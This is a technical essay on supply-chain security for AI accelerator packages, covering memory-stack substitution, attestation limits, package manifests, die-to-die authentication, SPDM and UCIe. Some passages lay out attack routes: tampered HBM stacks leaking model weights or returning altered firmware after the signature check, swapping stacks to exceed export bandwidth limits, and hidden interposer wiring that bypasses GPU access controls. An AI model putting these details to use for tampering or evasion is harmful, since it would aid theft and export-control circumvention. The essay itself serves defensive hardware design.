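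HBM4E, which Tom's Hardware expects in 2027, will also come in versions with custom base dies. The simplest would keep the standard interface and add logic or cache behind it. A more ambitious version would move the memory controller from the processor into the base die and connect the base die to the processor through a proprietary link. Researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, envisage adding small processors to the base die too. Such a die would have room for a key and an attestation circuit, but also for hidden logic that an inspector would struggle to distinguish from the rest. A proprietary link would at least make stacks harder to interchange.

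### Serial numbers without secrets

The 2015 HBM standard requires each stack to carry an 82-bit identification register called DEVICE_ID, which the processor reads through a slow serial test port. The register contains codes for the manufacturer and factory, the year and week of production, a 34-bit serial number, the memory density, and one bit per channel to show whether that channel works. The serial number field allows about 17 billion values, enough to give every stack its own.

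This would catch a careless substitution, such as a stack from the wrong manufacturer or one that was three years old, as soon as somebody compared the register with the shipping records. But the register contains no secret. Anyone who has handled a genuine stack can copy its 82 bits, and a purpose-built base die could return them on request. Including the serial numbers in the accelerator's signed attestation report would take little work and be worth doing, but the signature would prove only that the GPU had read those numbers.

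Later generations of HBM keep the same port. Cadence, a chip-design software company, says the port has been part of HBM from the first generation through HBM3, and its competitor Synopsys lists support for it in HBM4. There appears to be no public evidence that any manufacturer has added a cryptographic key to the stacks it ships.

The patent application *Attestation Logic on Memory for Memory Die Verification* (2023) proposes memory dies that each hold an identifier in fuses and derive a key pair from it. The die sends its public key to a host computer, which signs a certificate and registers the die as trusted. If a later check fails, the die's own logic can cut off access to its memory. According to the application, memory controllers already had attestation logic, but individual memory dies did not.

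Registration protects against a dishonest assembler only if the memory maker enrols the key before shipping the stack. In one version, registration happens when the memory first starts up with its host. In an accelerator, that would be after the packaging house had chosen and mounted the stack, so the host would register any substitute mounted there.

Fingerprints taken from the memory itself could also be faked. *Non-Invasive Techniques Towards Recovering Highly Secure Unclonable Cryptographic Keys* (Talukder, 2021) argues that signatures based on a chip's memory could identify remarked, overproduced and cloned parts. But an HBM stack's fingerprint would reach the GPU through the base die, and a compromised base die could send a recording of another stack's fingerprint instead.

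### Memory inside the trusted boundary

NVIDIA's security model treats the memory in the package as part of the GPU. A server processor with confidential computing encrypts the data it sends to its memory modules, because anyone with access to the server could tap the connections. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, found that the H100 leaves the data in its memory unencrypted and protects it with access controls alone. This reflects the threat model described earlier, which excludes probing inside the package and so leaves out the company that assembles it.

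Those controls are designed to stop the host computer from accessing the GPU's memory and registers. The GPU can set aside most of its memory (around 90% in Gu and colleagues' example) as a protected region that the host cannot read or write directly. A second firewall hides the GPU's control registers. To test it, Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of register space, four bytes at a time. About 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. This protects well against a snooping cloud administrator, but a malicious memory stack is on the GPU's side of the firewall, and the GPU routinely sends it unencrypted data.

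In *Guaranteeable Memory*, James Petrie suggests placing a small, open-source chiplet beneath the HBM stacks to observe memory traffic and help verify what an accelerator is doing. The chiplet could authenticate snapshots of the memory and the GPU's instructions without relying on the main die. A hostile chiplet in the same position would have access to the same data, including the weights of any model the GPU ran.

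Encrypting the traffic would take away much of that access. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all memory traffic would use 11% of an H100's computing power. That is a substantial share, though a customer whose model is worth billions might accept it. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a stack from corrupting data or returning an old copy, so the GPU would also need to check that each block was authentic and current. Even with these checks, the stack could still record which addresses the GPU used and when.

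Server processors encrypt data in the memory controller, on the processor die. If a custom HBM4E design moved the controller and its encryption into the base die, data would travel unencrypted between the compute die and the base die, and the base die would hold the key. A designer who wants protection from the packaging house should keep encryption on the compute die, even if the controller moves.

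NVIDIA may be changing its approach. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that its newer Rubin systems protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". This could mean that the memory is encrypted or that the existing access controls are better.

### Three reasons to swap a stack

The most ordinary motive for replacing memory stacks is money. A packaging house could mount stacks that the memory maker had rejected or graded as slow, and sell the good ones elsewhere. Recycled stacks are a smaller worry, since removing a stack from an old accelerator tends to ruin the stack. Testing is a reasonable defence. Micron's HBM3E has a self-test that runs at full speed and imitates real traffic, and burn-in should expose many weak parts. However, faulty memory cells in HBM can be permanently repaired, so a poor stack can be patched to pass testing and then fail early in a data centre. The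 swap does not affect the accelerator's identity, because the GPU keeps its key and firmware. The customer gets a genuine but less reliable device.

Memory that deliberately leaks or alters data is a much more serious concern but much harder to build. The attacker would need a custom base die or an extra chiplet under the stack. An extra chiplet would also have to fit under the lid, which must touch every stack and GPU die, and a Micron HBM3E stack is only 0.72 millimetres high.

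Getting the data out would also be difficult. A stack connects only to the processor, the power supply and its test lines, so it cannot send data to the outside world on its own. An attacker would probably need altered wiring or an accomplice with later access to the machine. NVIDIA's GPUs erase protected memory before another customer uses it, but a tampered stack could keep a copy of the data. A slow leak would limit how much an attacker could take. Jon Peddie Research gives Rubin up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4. Sending that much at one megabit per second would take about 27 days, though an encryption key would take only a fraction of a millisecond.

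A hostile memory stack could not read the GPU's fused identity key, but it might still make the identity misleading. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 copies firmware for its system processor into device memory at boot and checks the signature there. If the memory later returned different code, the attestation report could still describe the firmware that passed the check. Whether that would work depends on how much of this code the GPU keeps on its own die and whether the GPU checks the code again. NVIDIA hasn't published either detail, so an independent assessor should ask about both.

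The third motive is to evade a limit on performance. Suppose a government allowed exports of accelerators only if their memory bandwidth stayed below 5 terabytes per second. Six HBM3 stacks would provide 4.9 and comply. Micron quotes 1.2 terabytes per second for each HBM3E stack, so six would provide 7.2 and exceed the limit, but the package would look much the same from outside. Adding memory could get around a limit on capacity in a similar way.

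Faster stacks would work only if the GPU die's memory controllers supported them and its fuses and signed firmware allowed them. A designer can therefore block this kind of upgrade by putting the limits in the compute die. Without those limits, the accelerator's key would still be valid, but its certificate would cover a product that no longer matched its description. Software can easily measure bandwidth and capacity, but if the buyer wanted the faster memory, nobody who runs the test will report the result.

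### NVIDIA's HBM3 advisory

Repairs that alter a GPU's memory have already caused attestation failures. In an advisory about some of its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA says a diagnostic procedure can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, so the customer can keep using the GPU instead of returning it. An HBM3 stack has 16 channels, so losing one reduces that stack's bandwidth by about 6%.

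The repair also changed some of the measurements that the GPU reports during attestation. Older drivers did not recognise the new values, so genuine GPUs failed with a measurement mismatch. Of the four conditions in the previous section, C, R and S held but M did not. NVIDIA's remedy was to upgrade to driver version 550.127.05 or later. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier uses the driver version to fetch the matching list of accepted values, so the list for the newer driver presumably covered repaired GPUs.

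This is partly encouraging, because it shows that attestation on a shipping product can reflect a change in the memory configuration. The mechanism needed to enforce a limit on active channels through attestation seems to exist already.

But the measurements changed because NVIDIA's own procedure changed the fuses. A packaging house that replaced one good stack with another would have no reason to change the fuses, and nothing indicates that the measurements would differ. The advisory is evidence that attestation covers which channels are in use, but it doesn't mention a stack's manufacturer or serial number, so it doesn't show that attestation verifies who made the memory.

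It also shows a drawback of stricter measurement. Hardware changes for innocent reasons, and each accepted repair adds another configuration that the verifier must accept. NVIDIA advised customers to refer to the advisory when confirming with their security teams that such a failure was not a breach. That was correct for these GPUs, but staff who get used to dismissing memory mismatches may dismiss a real breach. A signed repair record for each GPU would let them check whether a repair explains the mismatch.

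### What an assembler could rewire

A foundry uses masks to print the metal wires in a passive interposer or silicon bridge, as in any other chip, and no setting can later connect a line to a different pad. But the packaging house chooses which interposer to mount, and in TSMC's case also makes it, so it could change the wiring by substituting a different one.

| Part | What fabrication fixes | What an assembler could still change | Main obstacle |
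|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | All its lines and pads | Which interposer goes into the package | New masks and a foundry willing to use them |
| Silicon bridge | The dense lines between two dies | Which bridge goes under them | The same, though a bridge is much smaller |
| Copper wiring in the moulded layer | Nothing until the packaging line forms it | Routes for power and slower signals | Comparison with the designer's drawings, by X-ray |
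| Solder joints | The positions of the pads | Whether a joint connects, or touches its neighbour | Connection tests |
| Substrate | Routes to the outer contacts | Which substrate goes under the module | Electrical tests at those contacts; X-ray |

A laboratory can also use a focused ion beam to cut or add individual lines on a bare interposer. The process is slow, so it is practical for a few packages at most.

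The memory data lines are the most valuable to intercept and the hardest to alter. At HBM3E's 9.2 gigabits per second, each bit lasts about 109 picoseconds. Signals in an interposer travel at roughly half the speed of light or slower, so each extra millimetre of wire adds at least 7 picoseconds. A detour to a hidden chip and back that added five millimetres of wire would take about a third of each bit's duration, before counting any delay in the chip itself. Even a simple tap adds electrical load, and because the 2015 standard specifies lines without terminating resistors to absorb reflections, a branch in the wire can distort the signal as well as slow it.

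Manufacturers already test for these problems because ordinary defects also cause them. The stack's test port can check whether each joint conducts, and the processor then "trains" the link by adjusting its timing until data arrives reliably. An altered line would tend to fail or have less timing margin than its neighbours. However, training is designed to compensate for small differences, so a pass shows only that the link works. A later section covers more sensitive methods, which measure the wires' delays and the impedance of the power supply.

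HBM's spare wires could also make a line that somebody had cut or diverted look like a common manufacturing defect. In the 2015 standard, each channel has 212 contacts, including eight spare data lines and one spare line for each of its two command buses. If a line fails, the system can route the signal through a spare and record the repair in fuses. The same repair on hundreds of packages would be more suspicious than a single repair, but a designer can look for that pattern only if the packaging house shares its repair data.

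Slow connections are a better target than the data lines because the data lines' timing limits don't apply to them. Besides the test port that the processor controls, the 2015 standard gives each stack a "direct access" port of up to 60 contacts, which lets the memory maker test the stack without going through the processor. An interposer with hidden wiring from those contacts to the outside of the package could let someone bypass the GPU's access controls. How much that person could read would depend on what the memory maker had built into the port and whether it still worked after testing. A designer can ask the memory maker to disable the port permanently, and can check the finished package for connections that are not in the drawings.

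Yield is the other constraint. An altered interposer needs its own masks and debugging. If the alteration cut assembly yield from 98% to 90%, the overall yield of 89% in the earlier example would fall to about 81%, so eight more packages in every hundred would be lost. NVIDIA would probably notice the drop over a production run, unless the packaging house altered only a few units or falsified its figures.

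These obstacles make it very unlikely that an outside contractor that buys its interposers would secretly rewire the memory links. A company that both makes the interposer and mounts the dies could more plausibly add a few slow connections, particularly in a small batch for one customer.

Reconfigurable interposers would make the wiring easier to alter because they contain switches that set the routes after fabrication. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) report that designers are adopting them to connect chiplets from many vendors. Someone who could change the configuration would not need new masks and could restore the original routes before an inspection. The interposer's active circuits could also monitor the wiring or check memory accesses while the accelerator runs, but the packaging house would be mounting those circuits too.

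## What it means for a package, rather than a die, to have an identity

When a B200 passes attestation, the customer knows that one enrolled GPU die is present and that it started with approved firmware. The customer usually also wants to know whether the whole package is the one NVIDIA designed, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have extended attestation that far. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, Blackwell attestation uses the same process as Hopper's and produces claims with the same structure and content. Hopper has one GPU die, so an unchanged format probably has no separate entry for a second.

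One die's key can't identify the whole package unless the report it signs includes a measurement that depends on the neighbouring parts. Without such a measurement, the die would send the same report if someone replaced the memory stack beside it, and no verifier could use the report to tell the two packages apart, however strong the cryptography.

More keys would help only partly. If both GPU dies signed, a verifier would know that both keys took part, but not that the designer's wiring connected the dies. The dies might not even be in the same package, since a relay could carry messages between two packages. Measurements of the wiring, which a later section covers, might fill that gap. The schemes below address the more basic problem of identifying which parts are present.

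### Naming the dies

A list of parts needs a name for each one. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, distinguishes two kinds of identifier in its public review draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026). Every copy of a product shares its class identifiers, while an instance identifier belongs to a single copy. A package identity needs instance identifiers. A document that listed only class identifiers could cover every B200, but it would still match if the packaging house replaced a memory stack with a reject of the same model.

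The best identifier for a die with its own key is the public key, because the die can prove that it holds the matching private key. Other dies may have only a chip number from wafer test, and an HBM stack has its 82-bit DEVICE_ID. These identifiers are useful, but anyone who can read one can copy it.

Some dies have nowhere to store even a number. Synopsys' *Chiplet Security*, a product page, says that the start-up values of 0.2 kilobytes of ordinary on-chip memory are enough to identify such a die. If 5% of those roughly 1,600 bits changed between readings, the same die would differ from its enrolled record in about 80 bits and an unrelated die in about 800, so telling them apart would be easy. But hashing the raw reading wouldn't work, because a single changed bit would produce a completely different hash. The list would have to hold the enrolled reading itself, or the die would have to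 correct the errors before hashing.

A passive silicon bridge has no circuit that can report an identifier. The foundry could mark its surface, but nobody can read the mark once a GPU die covers it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes the same difficulty with stacked chiplets, whose identifiers may be physically unreadable after assembly. Any entry for a bridge would therefore depend on the packaging house's own records.

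### Four ways to identify a package

The simplest scheme has one signing die sign for everything:

σ = Sign(K₁, m ‖ N)

Here K₁ is the signing die's private key, m its measurements and N the verifier's nonce. NVIDIA seems to use this scheme today. The measurements could include facts about other parts. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on composite devices describes a lead component that collects claims about parts that can't produce their own evidence. A GPU die could report the memory stacks' serial numbers in this way, but it can sign only what it receives over the wires. The Trusted Computing Group's draft allows one component to sign for others if a trusted path connects them. In an accelerator, the packaging house builds that path, and the draft warns that replay is possible if someone can get into the middle of it.

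A package manifest is a signed list that exists outside the dies. Its issuer computes

h = H(id₁ ‖ id₂ ‖ … ‖ id₁₀ ‖ A)

and signs the result. H is a cryptographic hash, the ten identifiers belong to the two GPU dies and eight memory stacks, and A is the assembly record, which might give the site, the date, the position of each part and the production lot of the bridges. The issuer should keep the full list with the hash, because the hash alone can't show which part has changed. The list is short. Eight 82-bit stack identifiers and two 48-byte hashes of public keys come to 178 bytes before the assembly record.

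On its own, a manifest only records what its issuer believed when signing it. For it to be useful later, the signing die must read its neighbours' identifiers at each boot and report them, so that the verifier can compare them with the manifest. The manifest must also include the signing die's public key, or someone could attach a valid manifest to a compromised package.

In the combined-evidence scheme, every die with a key signs its own measurements, and one die ties the results together. The B200 has at most two such dies, so the scheme reduces to

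e₂ = (m₂, Sign(K₂, m₂ ‖ N))

σ = Sign(K₁, m₁ ‖ H(e₂) ‖ N)

where e₂ is the second GPU die's signed evidence. The same nonce appears in both signatures, so nobody can combine a fresh report from one die with an old report from the other.

In *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA, propose that a server's root of trust sign one report that includes a hash of every device's evidence. Checking a server currently takes a separate transaction for each device, they point out, and the verifier then has to work out how the pieces fit together. Under the proposal, the evidence travels alongside the report, unaltered and with the device's own signature, and the verifier must check both layers. Someone who stole the root of trust's key could forge the outer report but not the devices' signatures. Semiconductor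 Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, which promotes products from the chip-security company Rambus, describes a similar structure inside the package, where one chiplet has a full root of trust and the others have smaller ones that supply it with evidence.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the combined signature proves the included evidence is intact and fresh, but not that the collector included every device or that the device labelled "GPU 0" really is GPU 0. To detect an omission or a substitution, the verifier also needs a manifest, a trusted record of which identities belong in the machine.

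The last scheme gives the package a key of its own:

K = KDF(s₁ ‖ s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are secrets held by the two GPU dies and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns its inputs into a key. Replace either die and K changes, so the package can no longer sign as itself. This comes closest to an identity that belongs to the package, but it has two awkward features.

One problem is that some circuit has to bring the secrets together. If the second die sends its secret, s₂, to the first, the first could keep a copy and go on producing K after the second die was removed. Anyone who recorded an unencrypted transfer could do the same.

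The joint key K doesn't exist until the dies are in one package, so nobody can enrol it earlier. If the packaging house has already swapped a die, enrolment will record the altered package's key as genuine. A joint key can therefore show that the package hasn't changed since enrolment, but confidence that it held the right dies to begin with depends on how carefully the enrolling party checked each one.

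### What each scheme would catch

The table shows how the schemes apply to a B200-style package, assuming that each GPU die has its own enrolled key, the memory stacks have none, and the manifest correctly lists the intended parts. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that the GPU dies have their own keys.

| Scheme | Swapped compute die (the one that doesn't sign) | Swapped signing die | Swapped memory stack | Added die |
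|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signing die | No | Yes, unless the substitute is enrolled too | No | No |
| Package manifest | If the substitute reports a different identifier | Yes | If the substitute reports a different serial number | No |
| Combined evidence | Yes, unless the substitute is enrolled too | Yes, unless the substitute is enrolled too | No | No |
| Joint key | After enrolment, yes; before it, only if somebody authenticates each die | The same | No | No |
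| Manifest with combined evidence | Yes | Yes | If the substitute reports a different serial number | No |

An enrolled substitute could be a genuine die from the scrap bin or one meant for another customer's package. Only a manifest listing the specific dies that belong in the package can reveal the substitution, which is a good reason to combine it with signatures from both GPU dies.

The memory column is weak throughout. A stack without a key can be listed but not authenticated. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023), a specification for data-centre hardware, aims for an inventory of all security-relevant devices, whether or not they can authenticate themselves. That is sensible for packages too, provided the manifest marks which entries rest on a key and which are just names. Otherwise, a reader who sees ten serial numbers under one valid signature could easily assume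 that all ten have been authenticated.

If SK hynix put an enrolled key in each base die, the number of dies that could sign would rise from two to ten. The other 64 are DRAM dies, and evidence about them would still come from the base die in their stack. This would still be a large improvement, because a packaging house can swap a finished stack far more easily than it can rebuild one.

No scheme detects an added die, because they all work by querying the expected parts. A relay chip or a wiretap can avoid detection by not responding. The Trusted Computing Group's draft acknowledges the same limitation for ordinary computer buses, where a component that doesn't respond when the bus is checked for devices remains hidden. Finding a die that doesn't respond requires physical measurement or inspection.

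### Intel's servers with several processors

Intel already gives one identity to several separately made chips. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect regions of memory from the other software on a computer and let a remote customer confirm that the processor is genuine. Large servers have two or more processors, each with its own secret in fuses, but software has to get the same keys whichever processor it runs on. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, describe how Intel arranged this:

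1. At first boot, the processors agree on session keys by exchanging signed messages through ordinary, unprotected memory.
2. They generate a random set of platform keys. Each processor encrypts its own copy with its fused secret, and the server stores the encrypted copies.
3. They produce a manifest that describes every processor holding the keys.
4. A registration service checks the manifest and issues certificates for the new platform.

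Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* adds that every processor signs the manifest. The service checks the signatures against a database of every processor certificate Intel has issued, looks for revocations, and confirms that the processors are compatible and validly arranged. If the check fails, SGX still works on the machine, but remote attestation doesn't.

This is encouraging for accelerators because the server's builder is in much the same position as a packaging house. The builder chooses and assembles the processors, but it can't get a counterfeit one accepted because Intel certified the real ones before shipping them. Two GPU dies with separately enrolled keys could register in the same way.

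However, this identity is looser than the joint key described above. Intel's platform keys are random and shared, and any one encrypted copy is enough to recover them. Intel wanted the server to keep working if a processor failed, so removing one doesn't change the keys. Moving processors between sockets doesn't change them either. A valid signature therefore shows that an approved member of the group is present, but not that the whole group is.

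Intel is much stricter about added processors. When a server detects a new processor, it turns SGX off until the registration service has approved the addition and the server has restarted. The existing processors then check the service's certificate and the new processor's signature before sharing the keys. Johnson and colleagues explain that the platform's certificate is an assertion that somebody evaluated the platform's composition, which would be false if an unvetted processor had the same keys. Owners can also turn this procedure off, in which case adding a processor requires new keys and a new registration. This stricter setting makes more sense for an accelerator, since there is ordinarily no reason to add a die to a sealed package.

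Two parts of Intel's design transfer less well. The registration service receives the platform's root keys, from which the server's certified keys derive, so it could impersonate the server. That might be acceptable to Intel's customers, but rival governments relying on the same accelerator would probably object. A scheme in which the dies send only public keys would avoid the problem. The manifest also covers only processors; Intel encrypts the data going to the memory modules but doesn't authenticate the modules. To improve performance, Intel also dropped SGX's earlier protection against someone physically altering or replaying the contents of memory from the multi-processor version.

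### Apple's paired sensors

Apple binds chips together more tightly. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the factory gives each Touch ID fingerprint sensor and its Secure Enclave, the protected processor that checks the fingerprint, a shared key unique to that pair. Each side contributes a random value, and they use the shared key to agree on a new session key. The main processor carries the fingerprint data between them but can't read it.

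A replacement sensor doesn't have the shared key, so it can't open a session. With help from a repair company, iMore found signs of this pairing in the iPhone 5s and concluded that Apple had matched each sensor cable to a single phone.

Pairing proves that the sensor is the one present when the factory wrote the key, not that it is genuine. If the factory paired a fake sensor, the phone would accept the fake and reject the genuine one. For an accelerator, the equivalent of the factory is the packaging house, so pairing would protect the package against later tampering but not against a swap the packaging house had already made. Pairing also gives a distant customer no evidence unless the Secure Enclave or its equivalent signs a statement about it.

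The device can enforce die pairing locally. A compute die that refused to run without its paired security die would stop a bypass even in a secret data centre where nobody asked for attestation. A pairing failure would be much more serious than in a phone, though. A phone with a mismatched sensor still accepts a passcode, whereas an accelerator that rejected one of its own dies might be worthless.

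Apple's external keyboard with a fingerprint sensor could be a model for involving the memory maker. At the factory, Apple uses a unique key to link the sensor to a small security block in the keyboard. The security block then pairs separately with the owner's Mac. Similarly, one company finishes an HBM stack before another joins it to a processor. SK hynix could put a certified key in the base die, and the GPU could later check SK hynix's certificate and pair with the stack. This scheme would rely on the packaging house only to connect the two.

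### Who signs the manifest

The packaging contractor is the obvious candidate to certify a package's identity, because it knows which part went where. In the system that *Semiconductor Engineering* describes from an account by Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions, each company in the supply chain issues a signed certificate at handover. The foundry issues wafer certificates to the chip designer's specification and under the designer's authority. The packaging contractor then signs a package certificate that contains its test and assembly data and hashes linking back to the wafer certificates.

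The links to the foundry's certificates prevent the contractor from listing a die that the foundry never certified, but not from listing one certified die and mounting another part, or from using one wafer certificate for two packages. A contractor that can write the manifest alone can give any substitution a valid manifest, at least for parts without keys.

The designer should therefore also have to sign, after making its own checks. It could send a fresh challenge to both GPU dies through the final tester and confirm that the replies match the listed keys. It could compare the serial numbers that the GPU reads with SK hynix's shipping records. It could also check whether any identifier already appears in another manifest. These checks would still work if the packaging house controlled the network, which is what Palmer's specification tells designers to assume about factories.

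The search for duplicates is the only one of these checks that might detect a copied memory serial number. An attacker who builds a stack that imitates a genuine one still has the genuine stack, and may want to sell it. If it ends up in another accelerator, the same number will appear twice. But that accelerator could come from a different designer, so SK hynix would be better placed than NVIDIA to keep this register. An attacker could avoid detection by destroying the genuine stack, but would lose its resale value.

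The packaging house's signature is still useful because it makes the company accountable for the manifest entries that nobody else can check, such as the bridges, and would be evidence in a dispute. But a verifier should reject a manifest that has only that signature. Existing formats leave this decision to the verifier. For example, the Trusted Computing Group's Platform Certificate, updated in January 2026, lists a computer's components with their manufacturers, models and serial numbers. Any entity may issue one, and the verifier's policy determines which issuers to trust.

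The company at the top of the supply chain can copy the contents of its suppliers' manifests into a single document. This is simpler because the verifier needs to trust only one signer, but the Trusted Computing Group's draft notes that the verifier must then trust that signer to copy correctly. If the signer is the packaging house, it would be better to include SK hynix's signed record unaltered, so that the verifier can check it directly.

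It is uncertain whether packaging companies will do any of this. Several people told *Semiconductor Engineering* that assembly plants lag behind wafer fabs in tracing parts. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, was preparing a standard called T26 for recording on a shared ledger how parts combine into larger products. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions had seen estimates that taking part would cost each factory at least $100,000. A company packaging AI accelerators could afford that, but a ledger only makes entries hard to change afterwards, including any that were false when recorded.

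### Rework, repair and scrap

Workers can replace a badly joined memory stack before the resin sets, so a manifest signed at bonding might be wrong by final test. The issuer should sign the manifest only after the package has passed its final test, and keep earlier versions as drafts.

The Trusted Computing Group handles later changes to computers with delta certificates, which record what a reseller or repairer has altered. An accelerator package should rarely need one because its parts are hard to replace, and a request to change the list of dies after shipment is suspicious in itself. Repairs that blow fuses, like those in the HBM3 advisory, alter the configuration but leave every part in place. A designer can distinguish configuration changes from part changes by putting the identifiers in the manifest and any repairs in a separate signed record.

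The Trusted Computing Group's draft notes that an old manifest may remain valid after a corrected one is issued. This is useful when the two manifests describe firmware versions that are both in legitimate use, but dangerous for a list of physical parts, because somebody could present whichever version matched the package in hand. Each manifest therefore needs its own number, so that the issuer can revoke it individually. Revoking the issuer's certificate would also work, but it would cancel every other manifest signed with the same key.

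Scrap is the larger problem. At the 89% yield in the earlier example, 100,000 started packages would leave about 11,000 failures containing 22,000 GPU dies, many with working keys. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne told *Semiconductor Engineering* that later analysis of the test data can turn a pass into a fail, so a die can also be rejected after it has received an identity. If every enrolled key is valid until NVIDIA revokes it, NVIDIA has to learn about each of these failures from the companies handling the parts, including the one it may have reason to doubt.

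A safer default would be for the verifier to require a current manifest naming the die as well as the die's own certificate, which would show only that the die was genuine. A scrapped package would never receive a manifest, so its keys would be useless for attestation even if nobody reported it scrapped. The packaging house could still write off a good package and sell it to a buyer who never asks for attestation. Palmer's specification recommends auditing the numbers of finished components, scrapped components and certificates issued. Comparing the number of manifests with the number of GPU dies delivered would show how many dies were unaccounted for, but somebody would still have to find them.

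## Certificates and challenges between dies

A package manifest can list any die, but a verifier can authenticate only dies that have their own keys. In servers, a network card or processor may already carry a certificate from its maker, and another component challenges it before relying on it. The same method would work between dies and needs no new cryptography. The harder questions are who creates the keys and whether the die that answers a challenge is also the one doing the work.

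### How one die checks another

Suppose a GPU die with a root of trust acts as the security die and has to check the die beside it before sharing any data.

1. The neighbouring die generates a key pair, or receives one from factory equipment.
2. The die's maker signs a certificate that links the public key to the die's model and serial number, and stores the certificate on the die.
3. After assembly, the security die reads the certificate and checks that its chain of signatures ends at a root the designer has approved.
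4. The security die sends a fresh random number, N₁. The neighbour picks another, N₂, and signs both.
5. The two dies agree on a secret key for their link and use it to protect what they send each other.

The signature in step 4 is

σ = Sign(sk, T ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂)

where sk is the neighbour's private key and T is a record of the messages so far. N₁ prevents replay, as the verifier's nonce does in attestation, and T would expose anyone who had altered the earlier messages, for example to push the dies towards a weaker algorithm.

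For step 5, each die picks a secret number, *a* or *b*, and sends gᵃ or gᵇ, where g is a public value. Both can then compute

K = KDF(gᵃᵇ ‖ T)

but an eavesdropper who sees gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to work out gᵃᵇ. The neighbour signs this exchange too, so a chip between the dies can't substitute values of its own.

The exchange so far authenticates the compute die to the security die, but not the reverse. A compute die that should run only under a genuine security die must also send the security die a challenge.

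### When the die gets its key

Most of these messages already have a standard form in SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, which the industry association DMTF publishes for servers. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) says a device should generate its own key if it can, because the private key then never leaves the device. The device generates the key from a random secret, which a die could keep in fuses or derive from a PUF, and must get the same key every time. A device that can't do this has to accept a key from outside equipment. DMTF warns that the device is in an "open state" until it receives that key, so the factory and the supply chain must be highly secure.

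Inside a package, it matters just as much whether the die gets its key at wafer test or after assembly.

| Origin of the key | What the packaging house receives | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the die, at wafer test | A certified die whose key nobody has seen | Divert the die, or relay its answers |
| Outside equipment, at wafer test | A certified die whose key the test equipment has handled | The same, and clone the die's identity if the tester leaks the key |
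| Inside the die, after packaging | A die with no identity | Mount a substitute and request a certificate for it |
| Outside equipment, after packaging | A die with no identity | The same, and perhaps copy the key into other chips |

Wafer test is the safer time to certify dies, because the maker finishes before the packaging house receives any. It is also less convenient. *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, by the Intel engineer Das Sharma, explains that testers can't probe the tiny solder bumps that join one die to another, so the die would need larger contacts through which a tester could read its public key. Some certified dies will also fail later, which creates the scrap problem described in the previous section.

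The protection is weaker if one company does both jobs, as TSMC may when it packages its own wafers. The certificate authority receives only a public key and can't tell whether a die on the wafer or some other computer generated it. The designer should therefore issue at most one certificate for each position on the wafer map, and compare the number issued with the number of dies delivered.

If the designer waits until after packaging to issue keys, only working packages get them, so scrapped dies have no valid identity. But a certificate request from a substitute die looks the same as one from a genuine die, because the signature on the request shows only that the sender holds the matching private key.

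SPDM would let a designer combine the two. A device can have up to eight slots for certificate chains. The maker fills slot 0 during manufacture, and others can use the rest. For example, an administrator might use one to claim ownership of a server component. An accelerator designer could have slot 0 filled at wafer test, then add its own certificate to slot 1 after final test to show that the die is in an approved package. In version 1.2 of the standard, every slot uses the same key pair, so the later certificate would still depend on the key from wafer test.

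The designer would also need to lock slot 0 and the key. DMTF says the chain in slot 0 is often permanent but doesn't require it to be. The slot must be written in a "trusted environment", which is how a packaging house would probably describe itself. DMTF suggests measures for securing such an environment, such as restricted access and audits, but requires none of them.

### What SPDM and UCIe leave to the vendor

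SPDM lets one component request another's certificates and measurements, challenge it, and open a protected session with it. Most of these commands are optional. DMTF makes the requesting component responsible for ensuring that the other supports enough of them, and a very simple device may return measurements without being able to sign them. Unsigned measurements offer almost no protection against a dishonest assembler, because whoever built a substitute die could make it return any values.

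Even signed measurements are only as reliable as the code that produces them. DMTF acknowledges that SPDM itself cannot detect a compromise of the trusted code, and the standard prescribes no way to protect or recover that code. DMTF has since updated its paper as the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) and published a draft of version 1.4 of the standard, the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2024), so a designer starting now should work from the later texts.

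UCIe, the open interface between dies, reaches further into the package but provides fewer guarantees about identity. Version 2.0, released in 2024, added a management layer through which one chiplet can discover, configure and test the others. According to Das Sharma, who chairs the UCIe Consortium, this layer is optional. In a package that adopts it, a "management director" coordinates the other chiplets and acts as the root of trust for management. The layer covers "various aspects of chiplet security", and the protection varies by function, but his paper doesn't describe the mechanisms.

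During discovery, each management element receives a unique chiplet ID, as Negi and Dixit describe in *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*. The ID is an address for routing messages, and a substitute die that followed the protocol would get one too, so discovery could easily give a false sense of security.

UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a tutorial given before version 2.0, was stricter. It says that the main die must contain a root of trust for secure boot and attestation, that every other die must have a smaller one, and that no secret key may travel between dies unencrypted. It also rules out management protocols complex enough to require a processor in each chiplet and calls for an "extremely small" footprint. A signing circuit doesn't strictly need a processor, but it does take up space, which makes the small footprint harder to achieve.

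Version 3.0 followed in August 2025. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* lists five new management features: firmware download, priority messages, longer management connections, shared signal pins, and fast throttling and shutdown. Die authentication is not one of them. Many management features remain optional, according to SemiWiki's *UCIe 3.0 Wiki*.

The director can load a chiplet's first firmware, so not every chiplet needs its own flash memory. A designer could still use this step for security by having the director authenticate each chiplet and withhold the firmware if the check failed. The chiplet would also have to verify the firmware's signature, because otherwise a substitute director could load any firmware.

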